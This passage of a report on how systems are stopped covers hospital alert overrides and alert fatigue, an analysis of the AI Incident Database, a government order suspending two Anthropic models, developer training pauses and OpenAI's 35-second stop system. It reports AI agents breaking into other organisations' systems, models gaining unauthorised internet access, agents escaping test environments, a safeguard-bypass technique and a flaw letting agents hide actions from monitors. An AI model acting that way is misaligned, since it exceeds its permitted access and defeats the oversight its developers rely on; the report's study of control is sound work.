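The differences in the table are very large, but the levels were not randomly assigned, so the differences may reflect the type of mistake as well as the type of stop. The type of mistake certainly mattered, since the hospital stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency but under 2% of those flagged for treating the wrong condition.

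One nasal spray accounted for 37% of all prescriptions stopped that year. Flags for the spray's dose had numbered between two and four a month, but there were 3,022 in May, after the hospital's pharmacists revised the dosage rule for children in April. The hospital's overall action rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, so a change in one rule can look like a change in how doctors treat alerts.

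### How often doctors override alerts, and whether they are right

*Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts in one year's records. They did not override the other 17,000 or so, which helps explain how alerts can improve prescribing in most studies even though people ignore most of them. When the researchers checked 65 overrides by hand, 12% didn't match the patient's chart because some alerts were missing from the chart.

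An override rate alone doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes, because many alerts are irrelevant, as in the hospital study described earlier. Responses to a narrower alert give some idea of what doctors take into account. This alert warns about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes affect how fast they break down some of these drugs. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 such alerts, or 63%. They accepted 96% when the patient had not used these painkillers before, but only 40% when the patient had. This difference shows that the doctors were not dismissing the alerts unread. They may have used good judgement, since the earlier users had apparently tolerated the drugs, or they may just have been reluctant to change a familiar prescription.

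*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) checks whether overrides were correct. A language model flagged problems in 77 prescriptions, and a pharmacist accepted 66 of the warnings and rejected 11. Measured against a reference standard, 61 of the acceptances and 10 of the rejections were correct. With only 11 rejections, the true share of correct ones could plausibly range from about 60% to nearly 100%. Reviewing was also the pharmacist's whole task, whereas a doctor on a ward sees alerts while doing other work.

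Other machine-learning systems try to raise fewer and better alerts by learning which prescriptions are unusual. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that one of them, MedGuard, flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that doctors accepted 57% of its alerts. The paper contrasts this with override rates of 46% to 96% for systems based on fixed rules. But MedGuard's override rate of about 43% is just below that range, and the override rate for another learning system, MedAware, is within it at 57%. Doctors could also accept a MedGuard alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may leave the prescription unchanged. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that doctors would have accepted fewer alerts from a rule-based system in the same clinics.

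### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many, especially false ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how doctors come to override alerts out of habit and so also miss the ones that could prevent harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) adds that when there are many alerts, people stop analysing each one and follow a rule of thumb instead.

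*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites a US medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged clinically insignificant. A doctor who dismissed all 48 unread as a rule of thumb would have been right about 44 times, but would have missed the four or so alerts that mattered.

Researchers have measured the effect of alert volume, but only weakly. The 2026 review cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses described their own attention at a single point in time, and shifts with many alerts are probably harder in other ways. The 2025 review cites another study that found less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them, but sicker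 patients may produce more alerts and leave less time to read them.

Alerts multiply partly because the people who commission them worry more about missing something than about interrupting clinicians. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), staff involved in governing the alerts said safety leaders had little tolerance for an alert that failed to appear. Others said managers used alerts to patch problems that needed better procedures. Banks file defensive reports for much the same reason, because the person who adds a flag doesn't have to read it.

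### What has reduced it

Removing alerts can raise acceptance, though sometimes only slightly. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer, and acceptance improved. If the redesign kept all four useful alerts, they would be one in three of the remaining 12. In another case, removing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity raised acceptance by only about two percentage points, to 7.4%.

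Doctors accepted 60% of the painkiller alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with no clear trend in between, which suggests that alert fatigue isn't inevitable. The alert appeared fewer than 500 times a year on average and concerned specific patients, so doctors had less reason to learn to ignore it.

Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert does less than one might expect. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients that required a reason for each override. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Such reasons would be more useful if the software checked a week later whether the doctor had done so. The Shanghai hospital issued 97% of the flagged prescriptions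 for which a doctor had entered a reason.

The Shanghai system also sends some of these prescriptions to a pharmacist, whose review isn't a binding stop. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the prescription goes out. This time limit expired in 295 of 1,384 reviews. The doctor can also reject a pharmacist's refusal by documenting a reason. Pharmacists refused 220 prescriptions. Doctors rejected 60 of those refusals, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions went out.

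Still, doctors accepted the pharmacist's objection in 160 of the 220 cases, although they had already seen the software's alert and explained why they disagreed with it. Evidently, a colleague can change a doctor's mind even after an alert has not. But pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of flagged prescriptions, and most hospitals couldn't afford to have them review hundreds of alerts a day. It would be better to have them review only the few alerts serious enough for a hard stop, with someone on duty to release the order quickly.

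### What other systems can learn from this

The evidence on attention probably applies well outside hospitals. An official who receives 48 flags a day, 44 of them wrong, has the same reason as a doctor to stop reading them. An agency should track how often each rule's flags are correct, and remove or rewrite the least accurate rules before it hires more reviewers.

The evidence on overrides applies less well to the invented agency, because the roles are reversed. In hospitals, software flags the decision of a trained person who has usually met the patient and may know that she has taken the drug safely for years. Letting the doctor override the alert makes use of that knowledge, which the software doesn't have. At the agency, people flag decisions made by software, so letting the pipeline proceed despite a flag discards what the claimant knows. The high override rates in hospitals are therefore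 a poor argument for letting an agency dismiss complaints.

Doctors also have a better chance than agency officials of learning from their mistakes. A patient who takes both drugs may bleed within days, on the same ward, while an official who wrongly ends a benefit may never hear that the recipient was evicted as a result. Reviewing rejected flags therefore matters even more at an agency than in a hospital.

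The delays in Philadelphia are a warning for any system in which waiting can cause injury. Holding up a new application, an urgent payment or a frail person's home care can harm someone, as three days without warfarin can, so a flag has to be more reliable to justify such a hold. The hold also needs a reviewer who receives the case automatically, and an alarm if nobody has opened it within hours. The agency could search every month for people hurt by its holds, as was done in the trial, and decide in advance how many such cases would make it withdraw the hold.

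## Evidence from AI incidents and AI developers

Hospital software records every alert it raises, but nobody keeps a complete record of the flags raised about AI systems. The closest substitute is a catalogue of cases in which AI did harm. Perez reviewed the best-known catalogue to see how often anything stopped the system.

### How often anything stopped the system

The AI Incident Database, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, gathers public reports of harms and near harms involving AI, from fatal car crashes to deepfakes. Perez developed his questions using 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the database as of May 2026. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently answered the questions for the other 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements himself or by rules he had registered beforehand. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental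 to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, something did:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

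The technical cut-off is the "kill switch" of public debate, and it was the rarest kind of stop.

The 80% figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so he records no stop for a shopping mall that withdrew its security robots days after one hit a small child. But he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. It is hard to see why he treats these two cases differently.

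### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked whether a stop would have been possible in each incident, and found none in which it was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In another 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or make the operator use them. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to develop the technology.

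| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All 632 incidents | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The pattern also reverses for AI agents and other systems that act over several steps with little supervision, such as self-driving cars. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving these systems. A law that gives regulators the power to stop them may therefore achieve little unless it also requires developers to build in a way to stop them.

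Much of the overall result depends on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a gap in the law, because the law mainly lacked a duty to remove it. He acknowledges that reliably screening such content isn't technically feasible either, so a reader could reasonably call many of these cases technical. Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Excluding those 331 reduces the share of cases attributed to missing authority from 80% to 58%, and counting them as technical reduces it to 28%. Perez's own check reverses only the 78 cases where the rule settled a disagreement between the models, and its lowest figure is 68%. The finding about physical harm doesn't have this problem, but it is based on only 64 cases.

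In 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Perez deliberately chose 24 hard incidents on which the models had agreed, re-examined them, and changed the answers for 5.

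The 80% figure is more robust. It rises to 86% if Perez resolves the contested cases the other way, and is 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

Systems that acted more independently were stopped more often. About 32% of the most autonomous systems were stopped, compared with 18% of ordinary software tools. One possible reason is that robotaxis need permits, which a regulator can suspend, while chatbots do not. Perez says the evidence can't establish the cause, and the models' judgements of autonomy were among their least reliable.

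### What an incident database leaves out

When a stop works well, there may be nothing to report. If a clerk holds a wrong cancellation and a reviewer corrects it, no journalist writes about it and no incident enters the database. The database includes near harms, but they aren't labeled consistently, so nobody knows how many it contains. If operators had stopped another 1,000 harmful systems in time without anyone reporting it, the share stopped would be 56% instead of 20%.

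The database also doesn't record flags systematically. In an incident with no stop, the operator may have ignored people's objections, or nobody may have noticed a problem until the harm was done. The 20% therefore doesn't measure how often operators act on flags. To learn whether AI companies do, we have to look at individual cases, including several from 2026, after Perez's data ends.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

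Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

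CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Americans lost access too because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A hold can be limited to one group only if the available data shows who belongs to it. The invented benefit agency would face the same problem if someone ordered it to hold all tenants' cases and its files didn't show who rents.

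Willison (2026), a software developer, published a log in which Fable 5 kept answering until about 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. One log can't show when the last user lost access. Perez cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. If the 90 minutes began when the directive arrived, Fable 5 kept answering for at least three hours after the deadline.

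Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence and the process. It understood that the government was acting on a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In its view, the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, known flaws, and nobody had shown any harm. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted this done under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

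The legal basis was the weakest part of the directive. An executive order on AI from earlier that month expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models, and Perez concludes that it gave the directive no support. The government also published no evidence, so the public had less to check than the invented agency would ask of an objector. The government may have had good reasons for secrecy, since describing a security weakness can help attackers, but a court or an inspector with clearance could have checked the evidence without publishing it.

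Access came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Some of the disruption caused by the stop therefore continued after access returned.

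It is unclear whether this stop was wrongful. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in the report that had prompted the order. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from that technique. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted its product back, and no independent body has published a review of the decision.

### Developers' own stops

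In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which could have ended the whole test, traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

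Several pauses followed:

| What the developer stopped | What prompted it | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its newest models, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model, Astra | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Stronger monitoring and security |
| Anthropic: some training of unreleased models, announced around 1 September | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Several weeks | Security criteria for staff moved to safety work |
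| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, 20 September | A model in training got limited internet access | 11 days | Attack tests, repairs and no internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's safety criteria not yet met | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Meeting those criteria |
| Anthropic: main training of its next model, announced 30 November | No incident | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security by January |

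In each case, the developer ordered the stop and also decided when it had done enough to restart.

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as the two reasons for the pause. Critics quoted by 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, asked how outsiders could verify that OpenAI had finished its security work. Some suspected that a "safety pause" might be a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. No public information supports that suspicion or could rule it out.

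Anthropic paused some AI training after disclosing incidents in July, including one involving Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This condition is useful because it ties the staff's return to finished work rather than to a date. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access.

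In September, OpenAI's own automatic monitor, another AI model that watches training, detected unauthorised internet access during a training run, and OpenAI paused far more than that run. Before restarting on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. They succeeded through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it then repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. The test was still better than repairing only the known fault, which would have left the others in place.

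Other incidents went unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, in June, but OpenAI only learned of it in August and reported it in September. By late October, a review of its agents' past activity had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

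The postponed release shows how easily a newer version can make a stop on an older one irrelevant. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use. It may well have fixed the problems in between. But an outside order that named only version 6.1 would not have covered 6.2, just as the Australian pause on one section of the law did not cover the neighbouring section. Such an order should name the dangerous ability or behaviour and apply to every later version until someone has tested that version for it.

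### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a nearly complete binding stop for its research systems, called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs a model requests permission from Control Room before producing any output. Control Room denies permission if someone has stopped the job. If Control Room itself fails, the models wait. This rule already covered the most advanced research and was due to extend to the rest. The company also keeps checking for models running outside the system, which it would otherwise miss.

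Work also halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

A stop takes up to 35 seconds to reach a model because the software keeps copies of recent permissions. If each of 1,200 agents took one action every five seconds, they could take 8,400 more actions in that time. OpenAI says it wants to reduce the delay to zero.

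Noticing a problem probably takes longer than stopping the system. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, about 50 times the 35 seconds. Better monitoring would therefore shorten the time to halt more than a faster switch would. But OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### What developers promise to do

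OpenAI now requires an approved safety case before starting any research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to run the job. How well it protects depends on who approves the case, and approval may become routine if the approver is a colleague under the same deadline.

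Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario, quotes the replacement, though a comment is weak evidence for the policy's exact terms. According to the comment, if Anthropic has a lead over its competitors, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.

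If the comment is accurate, the delay can end while the danger remains. A company with a two-month lead would have to wait at most two months, and one in second place wouldn't have to wait at all. The argument for such a rule is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but if every company reasons this way, none of them will stop. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind.

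In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, until January. This went further than its policy seems to require, because no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

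Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The article concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A developer could answer much of this criticism by giving an auditor the planned date and the restart conditions before the pause begins.

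In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation instead, including risk assessments, independent audits and limits on the pace of development. Under his plan, a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

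### Whether an outsider can order a stop

Outside evaluators generally can't stop a system when they find problems with it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who have the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Amodei's original proposal gave these evaluators a right to publish their findings. Perez notes that these arrangements are voluntary and rest on contracts rather than law.

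Public bodies have also given outside experts little power. The EU AI Act's scientific panel can issue an alert about a dangerous general-purpose model, but only the European Commission can act on it. A Connecticut pilot scheme due to start in 2027 will approve independent organisations to assess AI models, but they won't be able to demand access from developers that don't take part. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to punish safety staff who report a serious danger. Large developers must also keep an anonymous internal reporting channel and report to their directors every quarter. All of these measures lead to recorded objections rather than binding stops.

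The right to publish gives an evaluator some influence, because a developer may stop to avoid embarrassment, but publication can come late. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They published this on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

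Letting an evaluator halt a training run on its own authority would be a large step, since a mistaken halt could delay a company by weeks when it may already be behind its competitors, and a rival might try to influence the evaluator. A short hold on one run would limit the delay. Requiring an evaluator's signature before a restart would limit it further, because the developer has already stopped and the evaluator would only have to confirm the repairs. In September, METR or Redwood could have started checking during the 11 days OpenAI had.
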